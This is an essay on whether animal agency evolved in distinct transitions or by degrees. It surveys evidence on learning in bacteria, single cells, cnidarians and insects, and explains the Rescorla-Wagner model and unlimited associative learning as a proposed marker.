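# Did Agency Evolve in Steps or by Degrees? Learning, Goals and Self-Models in Animals, and What They Suggest About Trained AI

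## What counts as a transition, and what counts as gradual

Agency is the capacity of a system to select its own behaviour in pursuit of goals. A falling stone has no agency, a person planning a journey has a great deal, and a bee choosing among flowers or a rat that has learned to press a lever for food is somewhere in between. Agency is more a set of abilities than a single one: sensing the surroundings and coordinating a body, learning from events, acting because of the expected result, trying out options before acting, and keeping track of one's own body and knowledge. Authors disagree about which of these an animal needs to count as an agent. Agency is also distinct from conscious experience, which means having sensations and feelings. Much of the literature on how minds evolved is about experience, and its findings do not apply to agency without further argument.

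Several biologists, psychologists and philosophers hold that animal minds passed through a few distinct transitions, while others hold that minds arose by small steps with no sharp line between them. The dispute now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, who want to know whether agency in a trained system would appear suddenly or by degrees. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of treating three different questions as one.

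### Pace, form and consequence

One question is whether a trait arose gradually, through many small changes, or abruptly, through a few large ones. Another is whether the trait itself is graded, like body size, or all-or-nothing, so that an animal either has it or lacks it. A third is whether the trait, once it evolved, changed the lineage's evolvability, the range of new traits the lineage could readily evolve from that point.

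As the history of photosynthesis in plants shows, we can't safely infer that a trait evolved slowly because it comes in degrees, or that it evolved fast because it transformed life on Earth.

Plastids, the group of cell structures that includes the chloroplasts plants use to capture light, descend from free-living bacteria. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, divides their origin into phases. A larger cell engulfed the bacterium, genes then moved from the bacterium into the host's nucleus, and the host came to send proteins into the bacterium and regulate when it divided. The change took many steps, but its result looks all-or-nothing if we compare an oak, which has plastids, with a mushroom, which doesn't. More than 500,000 species of land plants descend from that one partnership, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues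 (2025) in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

A similar change happened between 90 and 140 million years ago, when an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a bacterium of a separate lineage and came to live by photosynthesis. Biologists know of three such species. Szathmáry calls cases like this limited transitions, which have the usual features of a major transition but not its vast spread of descendants. *Paulinella* also blurs the contrast between oak and mushroom, since some researchers regard its green bodies as developing plastids because the host already supplies them with proteins. The comparison with plants is rough, because counting species is a crude way to measure evolvability and *Paulinella* has had about a tenth of the time. Still, two similar changes, each built up in stages, have so far produced very different numbers of species,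 and nobody could have predicted the difference from how fast each change happened or how sharp its result was.

### Major transitions

The idea of a "major transition" comes from Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who published a book on it in 1995 and summarised it in a journal article that year, *The major evolutionary transitions*. They argued that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and that the evidence does not show that they generally do. Yet cells with a nucleus are more complex than bacteria, and animals are more complex than single cells. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith proposed that this increase came through a small number of reorganisations.

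They listed eight, which Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, sets out in order:

1. Replicating molecules came together inside protocells.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over from RNA as the store of genetic information.
4. Cells with a nucleus arose from simpler, bacteria-like cells.
5. Sexual populations arose from asexual clones.
6. Multicellular organisms arose from single cells.
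7. Colonies arose from solitary animals.
8. Human societies with language arose from primate societies.

The list was based on two criteria. Under the individuality criterion, things that could replicate on their own before a transition can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. A liver cell, for example, descends from free-living cells but can reproduce only within a body, and its line ends when the body dies. Under the information criterion, a transition brings a new way of storing information and passing it on.

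Several items on the list meet only one of the two criteria. The change from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and the origin of language all altered how information travels, but none of them obviously fused free-living things into a new individual. Critics therefore complain that the list lacks unity. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (2022), reports the worry that "major transition" has come to cover any event an author finds important, by any standard. He proposes keeping the individuality criterion and dropping the one about information. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, reaches the same conclusion and argues that the list should lose language and the genetic code and gain neglected events that did create new individuals.

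Szathmáry has defended the use of two criteria as "a feature rather than a bug", because the two kinds of change tend to need each other. A many-celled body, for instance, can divide labour among its parts only if the daughters of a liver cell are also liver cells, and that requires a new channel of inheritance on top of the genes. This explains well why the two criteria so often coincide. It is a weaker defence of counting items that meet only one of them, and Szathmáry's own revised list no longer counts sex as a separate transition.

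Under the strict definition, no change inside an animal's nervous system can be a major transition, because an animal that learns in a new way is still one animal. Saberi therefore treats transitions in cognition as a separate family. Like the transitions in life, they widened the range of what could evolve next.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) build on that shared feature in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They call the evolution of cognition a "mostly incremental affair" but also argue for five major transitions in how information flows through nervous systems. These claims are compatible because the first concerns the pace of change and the second its consequences. However large or striking a change is, they count it as a major transition only if it alters what descendants can evolve. They also warn that the changes people find most striking tend to be the ones that lead to humans.

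This definition raises a difficulty, because no trait can spread on account of what it will make possible for distant descendants. It has to bring some immediate advantage. Barron and colleagues give chromosomes as an example of a transition that did. Genes on one chromosome are copied together, which reduces competition among them, and genes that complement each other end up in the same offspring. These advantages were modest, but enough for selection to act on. Networks of genes regulating one another, and the complicated bodies such networks can build, came later. Anyone who proposes a transition in the history of minds should likewise explain what modest benefit it brought at first.

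Evidence that a transition has happened is also different from evidence about how it happened. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) look for a transition marker, a trait whose presence is evidence that a given transition is complete. Their marker for the transition to conscious experience is an open-ended kind of learning. Such a marker does not show how quickly the transition happened.

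### Differences of degree and kinds of creature

The case for continuity is much older than talk of transitions. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin granted that the mental difference between people and apes is enormous, but held that it was "certainly one of degree and not of kind". His evidence covered both experience and agency, including pleasure, terror, jealousy, attention, memory, imitation and reason, all of which he found in other animals at least in a rudimentary state. He allowed that self-consciousness and abstraction might be unique to humans, but suggested that they could be by-products of other advanced faculties, which could themselves result mainly from long use of language.

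In his chapter on the mental powers of humans and animals, Darwin also argued by comparison. He wrote that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet "numberless gradations" fill the wider gap, so the narrower one does not prove a separate origin. In terms of the three questions, Darwin moved from form to pace, reasoning that because the faculties come in degrees, they could have developed gradually. The argument is sound about what is possible, but it does not show that any particular faculty developed slowly, and it does not address consequence.

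Staged schemes usually begin with learning, and they all share a few terms. In habituation, an animal gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus that doesn't matter. In classical conditioning, it learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. In instrumental conditioning, it learns that an action produces a result, and it repeats the action more often if the result is good and less often if it is bad. Psychologists call both kinds of conditioning associative learning.

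In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) arranged creatures on the floors of a Tower of Generate-and-Test. On every floor, something produces varied candidates, a test eliminates most of them, and the rest remain. The floors differ in what the candidates are and where the testing happens.

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination blindly produce whole organisms as candidates, and the test is whether they survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also adjust during their own lives. Such an animal tries different actions until one works, and built-in reinforcers make it likely to repeat the successes. This works unless an early error is fatal. Popperian creatures first test actions in their heads, which, in the phrase Dennett takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, "permits our hypotheses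 to die in our stead". For this test to be useful, the creature needs a good deal of information about the outside world, organised so that the actions it favours internally are mostly those that would actually succeed. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, do this inner testing with tools that others have designed, above all words.

Dennett himself called the scheme "outrageously oversimplified". It puts the floors in order but leaves open how fast any lineage climbed from one to the next. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) examines whether even the order holds. He notes that evolution produces a branching tree, but says the tree can still have something of a tower in it if every species with the later capacity also has the earlier one. The two kinds of conditioning seem to fit this pattern, going by a 2013 survey of learning in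 invertebrates. Classical conditioning appears in most of the animal groups surveyed. Instrumental conditioning appears in fewer groups, with many gaps between them, and only in groups that also show classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith thinks the gaps suggest that instrumental learning evolved several times.

He is cautious about how much this shows. A blank in the survey may mean only that nobody looked, or that an experimenter used the wrong stimulus. The two kinds of learning are also harder to tell apart in experiments than their definitions suggest. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food may have learned that pressing brings food, or that the feeling of pressing predicts food, which would be classical conditioning.

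### The family tree and its gaps

Arguments about when a capacity arose depend on the animal family tree. Jellyfish, anemones and corals are cnidarians, with radial bodies and no central brain. Nearly all other familiar animals are bilaterians, which have a left and a right side. Bilaterians divide into two main branches, one containing the arthropods (insects, spiders, crabs) and molluscs (snails, clams, octopuses), and the other containing the vertebrates, including mammals. Godfrey-Smith gives the earlier dates below; those for vertebrates and mammals are round figures from the fossil record.

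| Event | Millions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Animals evolve from single-celled ancestors | 700 to 1,000 |
| Cnidarians and bilaterians separate | about 650 to 700 |
| Ediacaran period, with the first fossil traces of animals | 635 to 540 |
| Cambrian period begins; arthropods and molluscs soon appear as fossils | about 540 |
| Oldest vertebrate fossils | about 520 |
| Oldest mammals | a little over 200 |

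No living species on this tree is the ancestor of another. People and jellyfish both descend from an animal that lived more than 600 million years ago and was neither, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since. A row of living animals from jellyfish through worm and fish to ape is therefore not a record of history. Sea squirts don't fit neatly into such a row. They are much closer relatives of the vertebrates than bees are, but they lead simple lives, and the 2013 survey has no report of even classical conditioning in them, while bees show both kinds.

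We can use living species to make inferences about the points where branches meet. If two branches share a capacity, either their common ancestor had it or each evolved it separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, researchers have reported classical conditioning in an anemone. If that report is right, this kind of learning either evolved before cnidarians and bilaterians split or evolved at least twice, and we can't tell which from the anemone alone.

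Extinction can make a gradual change look like a sudden one. Suppose a capacity grew in a hundred small steps along one lineage, with a side branch splitting off at each step, and every side branch except the earliest then died out. A biologist comparing the survivors would find animals with almost none of the capacity and animals with all of it, and might well conclude that it had evolved in one leap. Darwin thought that an ant and a scale insect, which fastens itself to a plant when young and never moves again, differ more in mental power than a human and an ape do. Other insects bridge that gap, but no living animal bridges the gap between apes and humans, which Darwin attributed to "many forms having become extinct". Neanderthals are one such form, and Mills and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether modern humans drove them out.

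Extinction can also make something that evolved repeatedly look unique. Mills and colleagues draw on work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who looked at innovations that had arisen many times, fairly recently. Among the groups that had independently evolved them and left fossils, he found that 50 to 75 per cent contained five species or fewer. Groups that small vanish easily. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise it as a second origin of plastids.

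A real leap would leave the same gap between living species as the extinction of intermediates, so the gap is not evidence that a capacity evolved gradually. Someone who appeals to lost intermediates can defend a gradual account against almost any observation. Fossils can sometimes settle the question for teeth and limbs, but they only occasionally preserve the outline of a brain and hardly ever show what the animal could learn. For the capacities that make up agency, most of the evidence has to come from how each capacity works in living animals and whether any of them has only part of it.

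## Sensing, coordination and learning without a brain

Bacteria, single-celled pond organisms and jellyfish have no brain, but they sense their surroundings and change their behaviour in response, and some learn. Studying them helps show which parts of agency need a brain. The evidence below is about behaviour and leaves open whether any of these organisms has experiences.

### How a bacterium finds food

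The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a random new direction. The bacterium can't steer towards food, but it gets there by tumbling less often while conditions are improving, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

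The cell is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to compare the concentration of food reliably between its two ends. It compares the present with the recent past instead:

1. A food chemical, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to receptors on the cell's surface. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, less active.
2. While CheA is less active than usual, the cell adds small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors. While CheA is more active than usual, the cell removes them. The tags raise CheA's activity, so within seconds they cancel the effect of the food. The number of tags is then a record of the concentration a few seconds ago.
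3. CheA's activity depends on both the food bound now and the tags. If the concentration is rising, the tags lag behind and CheA stays below its resting level. If it is falling, there are too many tags and CheA rises above that level.
4. Active CheA switches on a messenger protein that makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it.

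The memory works over a wide range of concentrations because the number of tags keeps changing until CheA's activity returns to its resting level. Roughly, d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*), where *m* is the number of tags, *a* is CheA's activity, *a*₀ is its resting level and *k* sets how fast the tags change. The tags stop changing only when *a* equals *a*₀, whatever the concentration. CheA therefore returns to the same activity in thin and rich surroundings, and the bacterium can detect a small change in either.

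Chemotaxis includes sensing, memory, comparison and a choice between two behaviours. Whether it also includes learning depends on how long a change has to last. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. The bacterium's memory lasts for seconds, and its rule for using that memory stays the same, so after a hundred encounters with aspartate it responds much as it did to the first.

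### Habituation in a single cell

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell, up to about a millimetre long, that anchors itself in ponds and filters food from the water. If something jolts it, it contracts into a ball within milliseconds and takes about a minute to stretch out again. It can't feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless jolts. After repeated taps, it stops contracting. This is habituation rather than exhaustion, because a cell that has stopped responding still contracts if the tap is strong enough.

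In recent experiments, researchers tapped dishes of *Stentor* 60 times, let the cells rest, and then tapped them another 60 times. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after 11 taps in the first series and after about 36 per cent fewer in the second. The cells had partly recovered their response but had kept something that made relearning faster. This advantage faded with longer rests, largely independently of the recovery, which suggests that the cell has two memories working at different speeds.

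The same experiments show that an average can change gradually even when most individuals change abruptly. The average response of 100 cells declined smoothly, but at one tap a minute most individual cells switched quite abruptly from contracting to not contracting. The average looked gradual because the cells switched at different times, anywhere from about the third tap to the twenty-seventh. With taps two or three minutes apart, the individual cells changed more gradually too.

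UCSF (2026), where much of the recent *Stentor* work took place, reports that the cell learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. However, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs blocking protein production sped up habituation in *Stentor*, whereas they tend to impair lasting memories in animals. Similar molecules may therefore do different jobs, and the similarity alone doesn't show that animals inherited this way of learning from single-celled ancestors.

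Like *Stentor*, the slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell that can habituate. It learns to ignore unpleasant but harmless chemicals. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how one cell can pass the learned response to another by fusing with it.

### The dispute over association

It is much less certain that single cells can learn that one event predicts another. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Beatrice Gelber, who worked in the 1950s with *Paramecium*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of these cells, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After this training, she lowered a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. The count was higher than before training and higher than in an untrained group. A third group, trained with only clean wires, showed no such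 increase.

Her critic Donald Jensen suggested a simpler explanation, that bacteria had come off the wire into the water and the cells were gathering where the food was. Gelber replied that she had stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her main result, but it disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously after training, as we would expect if leftover food were the cause.

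Gershman and colleagues argue that this criticism was accepted too readily. Animals stop responding to a signal if food is just as common without it, and stirring spreads the food through the dish, which breaks the link between food and wire. On this reading, the cells had learned the link and then revised what they had learned. This is possible, but experiments that show this effect in animals usually give extra food or shocks without the signal throughout training, and a single stir at the end is much briefer.

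It is also unclear what signal the cells could have learned. Gelber's trained cells didn't approach the wire when she tested them in the dark, so she inferred that they were responding to light from it or to its shadow. Yet *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* notes that Katz and Deterline reproduced her finding entirely in the dark. Leftover bacteria would easily explain this result, but a learned response to light or shadow would not. Gershman and colleagues consider Gelber's demonstration convincing, which seems too strong, but they make a good case that her work deserved a proper follow-up.

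Other early evidence is weaker. *Paramecium* and *Stentor* get faster at escaping downwards from a narrow tube, but *Stentor* still swam downwards more often when experimenters put the exit at the top, which is evidence against learning. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* also criticises a report that *Stentor* learned to contract at a light paired with electric shocks, because the experimenter had not tested cells that received shocks alone. A strong shock can make an organism react more to everything. Psychologists call this sensitisation, and it can look like conditioning even though the organism has not learned that one event predicts another.

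Researchers usually rule out sensitisation by giving another group the same stimuli at unrelated times. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) did this in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, using a vibration and an electric shock. The paired cells increasingly made their avoiding movement during the vibration, before the shock arrived, while the unpaired cells showed no sustained increase. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* nevertheless treats sensitisation as not ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the unpaired group. The 1979 experiment may be better evidence of associative learning than Gelber's.

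De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, used an electric field as the signal and an attractive chemical as the reward. After encountering both together, many of the amoebae moved in the field as if the chemical were still there. This behavior lasted 44 minutes on average.

In the newest experiment, from 2026, Gershman's group gave *Stentor* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells' response to the weak tap rose over roughly the first ten pairs, then gradually faded. Conditioning would explain the rise, and habituation could explain the fade. But sensitisation by the strong taps would also produce a similar rise, and Refractor's article mentions no control group that received the two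 taps at unrelated times. Associative learning in single cells is plausible and has some support from controlled experiments, but so far the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for habituation.

### From collections of cells to nerve nets

A single cell can coordinate itself through chemicals moving around inside it, but an animal must also get many cells to act together. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) divides the solutions into three stages, each building on the one before.

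In collective coordination, cells adjust to one another through contact or local chemical signals, and no cell specialises in the task. Sponges, which have no neurons, work this way. They can contract the whole body to "sneeze" out waste, but they do it slowly because the signal has to pass from cell to cell. Placozoans, flat microscopic animals that also lack neurons, change shape to form a temporary stomach over their food. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, are single cells that sometimes form colonies. These colonies change shape, which alters the flow of water carrying their food.

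In specialised coordination, certain cells do the coordinating. Neurons are the main example, and cells that release hormones are another. In integrated coordination, these cells form larger structures such as ganglia (clusters of neurons), nerve cords and brains.

The last two stages correspond to the first two of Barron and colleagues' five proposed transitions, the arrival of nerve networks and then of centralised nervous systems. Nejad Kourki calls collective coordination "transition zero", because a body had to act together before any of its cells could specialise in coordinating it. He also identifies the immediate benefit that a transition needs, since the changes of shape help sponges, placozoans and choanoflagellates feed.

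The stages overlap. In placozoans, the upper layer of cells does most of the contracting, which is a slight specialisation, but those cells also have other jobs. Jellyfish and their relatives have mostly diffuse nerve nets, but also some ganglia and, in many species, a nerve ring around the mouth. Some stages also evolved more than once, and some lineages may have returned to an earlier stage. Integrated coordination arose independently in cnidarians and bilaterians, neurons may have evolved separately in the comb jellies, and placozoans may descend from animals that had neurons and lost them.

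*Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish a few millimetres long, is the textbook example of a simple nerve net. Christophe Dupre and Rafael Yuste, in *Non-overlapping Neural Networks in Hydra vulgaris* (2017), made its neurons glow when active and recorded nearly all of them while the animal moved. They found three networks running through its whole body, one active when *Hydra* shortens, one when it lengthens in response to light, and one when it contracts across its width. A fourth, smaller network near the mouth is active when the animal nods. No neuron belonged to more than one network. *Hydra* therefore has no centre that directs the rest, but its nervous system is more organised than the phrase "nerve net" suggests.

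### Conditioning a jellyfish and an anemone

Habituation and sensitisation are well documented in *Hydra*, jellyfish and anemones. In 2023 two research groups published stronger evidence that cnidarians can also learn associations.

Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues studied *Tripedalia cystophora*, a box jellyfish about a centimetre across that hunts among mangrove roots. It has 24 eyes on four small structures called rhopalia, each with about a thousand neurons. In murky water a nearby root can have the same faint contrast as a distant one in clear water, so the animal has to learn how much contrast means danger. The researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes that looked like distant roots. The animals often bumped into the wall at first, but within seven and a half minutes they were staying about 50 per cent further from it, making four times as many successful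 turns and hitting it half as often. In a plain grey tank, where the wall gave no visual warning, they kept hitting it.

The group then removed rhopalia from jellyfish and showed the isolated rhopalia moving grey bars. The rhopalia didn't respond to faint bars until the researchers paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision. After that, they produced the signals that make a jellyfish turn away, so the learning happens in the rhopalia themselves. Bielecki and colleagues describe the jellyfish's behaviour in the tank as instrumental conditioning. But an isolated rhopalium can't swim away from anything, so what it learned looks more like classical conditioning, an association between the bars and the pulses.

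The sea anemone *Nematostella* is a better test of whether learning needs a centre, because it has no rhopalia and its neurons form a diffuse net. In the 2023 experiment, one group of anemones received light and a mild electric shock together during 50 minutes of training, and another group received them at separate times. Ten minutes later, the researchers switched on the light alone for a minute, and observers who didn't know which group each animal was in counted how many pulled themselves in.

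| Group | Anemones retracting at the light |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| Before training | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

The difference between 72 and 30 per cent matters most (*P* = 0.001), because those two groups experienced the same events and only the timing differed. This result is much cleaner than any of the classic ones for single cells.

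If both findings hold up, they make an early origin for associative learning somewhat more likely than the anemone finding alone does, because anemones and jellyfish belong to cnidarian branches that separated very long ago. But nobody has shown that the two animals learn by the same mechanism.

### How far to stretch the word "cognition"

Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this cognition. Nejad Kourki borrows two terms for the opposing views from Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims. Oligoextensionalists restrict cognition to a few groups, typically animals with nervous systems, while panextensionalists extend it more widely, in the extreme case to everything alive. Those who use the word broadly often speak of "minimal" or "basal" cognition, a term that Godfrey-Smith also uses in his gradualist account of minds.

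The broad use has encouraged people to look where others assumed there was nothing to find. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeselii*, when repeatedly irritated, first bends away, then reverses the beating of its surface hairs, then contracts and finally detaches. Specialists largely dismissed this observation after later researchers failed to repeat it, even though those researchers had used a different species. Work published in 2019 using *S. roeselii* supported Jennings. Gershman and colleagues see the dismissal as a sign that people were less critical of experiments that gave the expected answer. They also point out that ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*, have many of the molecules involved in animal memory.

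The opposing worry is that the word "cognition" will become too broad to distinguish anything. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes bacteria as learning from experience and storing memories across generations. Kukushkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that human kidney cells in a dish respond more strongly to spaced pulses of a chemical than to the same amount given all at once, much as students remember more from spaced study. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) extends the search for learning to ecosystems. Each comparison may be accurate, but if cognition includes every lasting response to past conditions, calling a cell cognitive means little more than calling it alive.

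Both sides have a point, and they agree about most of the observations. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims would let evolutionary and experimental evidence settle the boundary instead of fixing it by definition. That requires suitable tests, and it is unresolved whether tests designed for animals can simply be applied to microorganisms, according to the description of a November 2026 Edinburgh workshop that Sims co-organised (McGivernLab, *Events*). Nejad Kourki largely avoids the word "cognition" by studying coordination, and suggests keeping it for fairly fast, reversible processes. For questions about agency, it seems more useful to name the particular capacity. "Bacteria compare concentrations over a few seconds" is clearer and easier to check than "bacteria have minimal cognition".

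### Brains and learning as dividing lines

These cases make having a brain a poor criterion for agency. An anemone can learn an association without a brain, while some animals with brains have failed similar tests. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes attempts to train two species of flatworm, which have small brains, using pairings of light, ultraviolet light and shock. In one test with 18 worms, responses to the signal did not increase over five blocks of training. Flatworms might still learn with other stimuli, but the result shows that having a brain doesn't guarantee passing such a test. Having a brain is also a matter of degree, because ganglia, nerve rings and rhopalia fall between a diffuse nerve net and a brain.

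"Can learn" is no better as a criterion unless we specify the kind of learning. If habituation is enough, *Stentor* and slime moulds qualify. If association is required, at least some cnidarians qualify, *Paramecium* and *Stentor* are in doubt, and *Hydra* is excluded unless someone demonstrates association in it. The open-ended learning that Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka use as a marker is a far more demanding standard, and none of the experiments described here tests for it.

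The evolution of brains could be an important transition even if it is a poor boundary for agency. Barron and colleagues argue that complex bodies with limbs are possible only with a centralised nervous system, which can coordinate the whole body while its parts do different things. That would make the first brains very important even if the animals that had them learned no better than an anemone.

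## Unlimited associative learning as a proposed marker

The anemones in the 2023 experiment learned to connect one simple signal, a light, with a shock. A honeybee can learn that several colours in a particular arrangement mean sugar, and can revise this when the sugar moves. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka call the anemone's kind of learning limited associative learning and the bee's unlimited associative learning (UAL). They have argued for about two decades that UAL is evidence that a lineage has completed the transition to conscious experience. The proposal is mainly about experience, but it also matters for agency, because they hold that UAL could not have evolved in animals unable to select their own actions or distinguish themselves from their surroundings.

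### Learning from surprise

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for simple associative learning, which Navarro, in *RW1972*, calls the most influential model of its kind. Its central idea is that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. Each cue, such as a light or a tone, has an associative strength *V*, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when that cue is present. If several cues are present, their strengths add up. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

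Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *λ* is what happened (1 for food, 0 for no food) and Σ*V* is what the animal expected, the total strength of all the cues present. The difference between them is the prediction error. How fast the animal learns depends on *α*, which varies with the cue, and *β*, which varies with the outcome.

Suppose *αβ* is 0.25 and a light comes before food. The light's strength starts at 0 and rises to 0.25 after one trial, 0.44 after two and 0.58 after three. The steps get smaller because the food becomes less surprising. If an experimenter adds a tone once the light has reached full strength, the tone gains no strength, even though food follows it every time, because the animal already expects the food. Psychologists call this blocking. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, cite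 it as evidence that animals learn from prediction errors, not simply from events occurring together.

### Why separate cues are not enough

The rule works well for single cues, but adding up separate strengths causes trouble when a combination means something different from its parts. Suppose that cue A alone brings food, cue B alone brings food, and A and B together bring nothing. If the animal has already learned about A and B separately, each has a strength of 1. When they first appear together, the animal expects 2 and gets 0, so the prediction error is −2, as Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, work out. With *αβ* at 0.25 again, the next few trials go like this:

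| Trial | Expected | Received | Error | Strengths of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A alone | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.625 and 0.5 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.625 and 0.625 |
| A and B together | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.31 and 0.31 |

Even if the three kinds of trial keep repeating in this order, the animal ends up expecting 0.2 from either cue alone and 0.8 from the two together, which is the wrong way round. No pair of strengths for A and B could solve the problem, since each would have to equal 1 while the two added up to 0.

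The animal can solve this problem, known as negative patterning, if it treats "A and B together" as a further cue. A and B can then keep their strengths of 1 while the combination takes a strength of −2, so the total for the pair is 0. To do this, the animal must represent the pair as something distinct from its parts. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes that both people and animals can solve negative patterning problems. The reverse problem, in which only the pair brings food, is a weaker test, because an animal that only adds up cues can solve it by giving A and B a moderate strength each and responding only when it meets both.

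People seem to store combinations even when they don't have to. In an experiment by Brudan and colleagues, 207 students predicted how a fictional creature would react to various foods. After they had learned which foods produced a reaction, some students saw one of those foods stop producing it when shown alone, and others saw two of them stop producing it when shown together. When the setting later changed, the students who had seen the foods together were more likely to go back to their old predictions about a single food. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain this, but versions that include combinations can. In those versions, part of what these students learned when the reactions stopped was about the pair, so it didn't carry over to one food alone.

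Artificial neural networks have a similar limitation if they connect inputs directly to outputs and learn by the "delta rule". *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the Rescorla-Wagner rule as essentially a version of this rule, which engineers had published about a decade earlier. Adding layers between the inputs and outputs lets a network build its own intermediate representations, including representations of combinations of inputs.

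Some animals appear to have only the limited kind of learning. Bronfman and colleagues report that the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* can link each feature of a compound stimulus to a reward but has never been shown to learn about the compound as a whole. The sea slug *Aplysia* can strengthen or weaken connections between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes, but there is no evidence that it can learn about a stimulus that initially means nothing to it.

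### The five features of UAL

Being able to learn about combinations of cues greatly increases the number of associations an animal can form. An animal that can distinguish ten colours, ten shapes, ten smells and ten sounds has 40 separate cues to learn about, but 10,000 combinations of one from each group. The learning is called "unlimited" because an animal with UAL could never form all the associations open to it within its lifetime, even though its senses and way of life restrict what it can learn.

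*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* defines UAL by five features. One is that the animal can learn about compound stimuli, as honeybees do when they learn visual patterns made of several elements. Another is that it can learn about novel stimuli, which it has no inborn reaction to and has never met alongside a reward or punishment. Fruit flies can learn about visual patterns that are both novel and compound.

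UAL also includes second-order conditioning, in which an animal builds a new association on one it has already learned. If a goldfish learns that a light predicts food and then that a tone predicts the light, it may respond to the tone even though food has never followed the tone. Goldfish, rats, rabbits and pigeons have all shown this kind of learning. An animal that can repeat the process can build long chains of associations.

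In trace conditioning, the signal ends before the outcome begins. A rabbit might hear a tone and then, after a silent gap, feel a puff of air on its eye. To blink in time, it has to keep some trace of the tone through the gap. Rabbits can learn this, but damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, makes it harder.

The remaining feature is the ability to quickly change the value attached to a stimulus or an action. Honeybees can do this when sugar stops coming with one scent and starts coming with another. The proposal also includes the ability to adjust when a reward itself loses its value, which psychologists test with outcome devaluation.

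Bronfman and colleagues required only compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. The current list has five features, presented as a natural cluster in which each ability depends on the others in realistic conditions. An animal in the wild often sees only part of a pattern, such as a predator's tail, and has to recognise the whole. Learning that something else predicts the tail is then a form of second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns seen one after the other, the animal has to remember the first. A good feeding place can also become dangerous overnight, so this learning would be of little use if the animal couldn't revise it. This explains why the features would be useful together, but experiments are needed to find out whether animals that have one feature usually have the rest.

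### How a marker is supposed to work

The argument from learning to experience is modelled on research into the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is but broadly agree on a list of capacities that would be enough for something to count as alive. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed eight: keeping a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating the internal environment, growth, reproduction and eventual death. He then proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to produce lineages that vary in an open-ended way, as a single trait that would require all eight. The DNA system is the only known biochemical example. Gánti also sketched the simplest system that might have all these capacities, the chemoton, which combines a metabolic cycle, a membrane and an information-carrying molecule.

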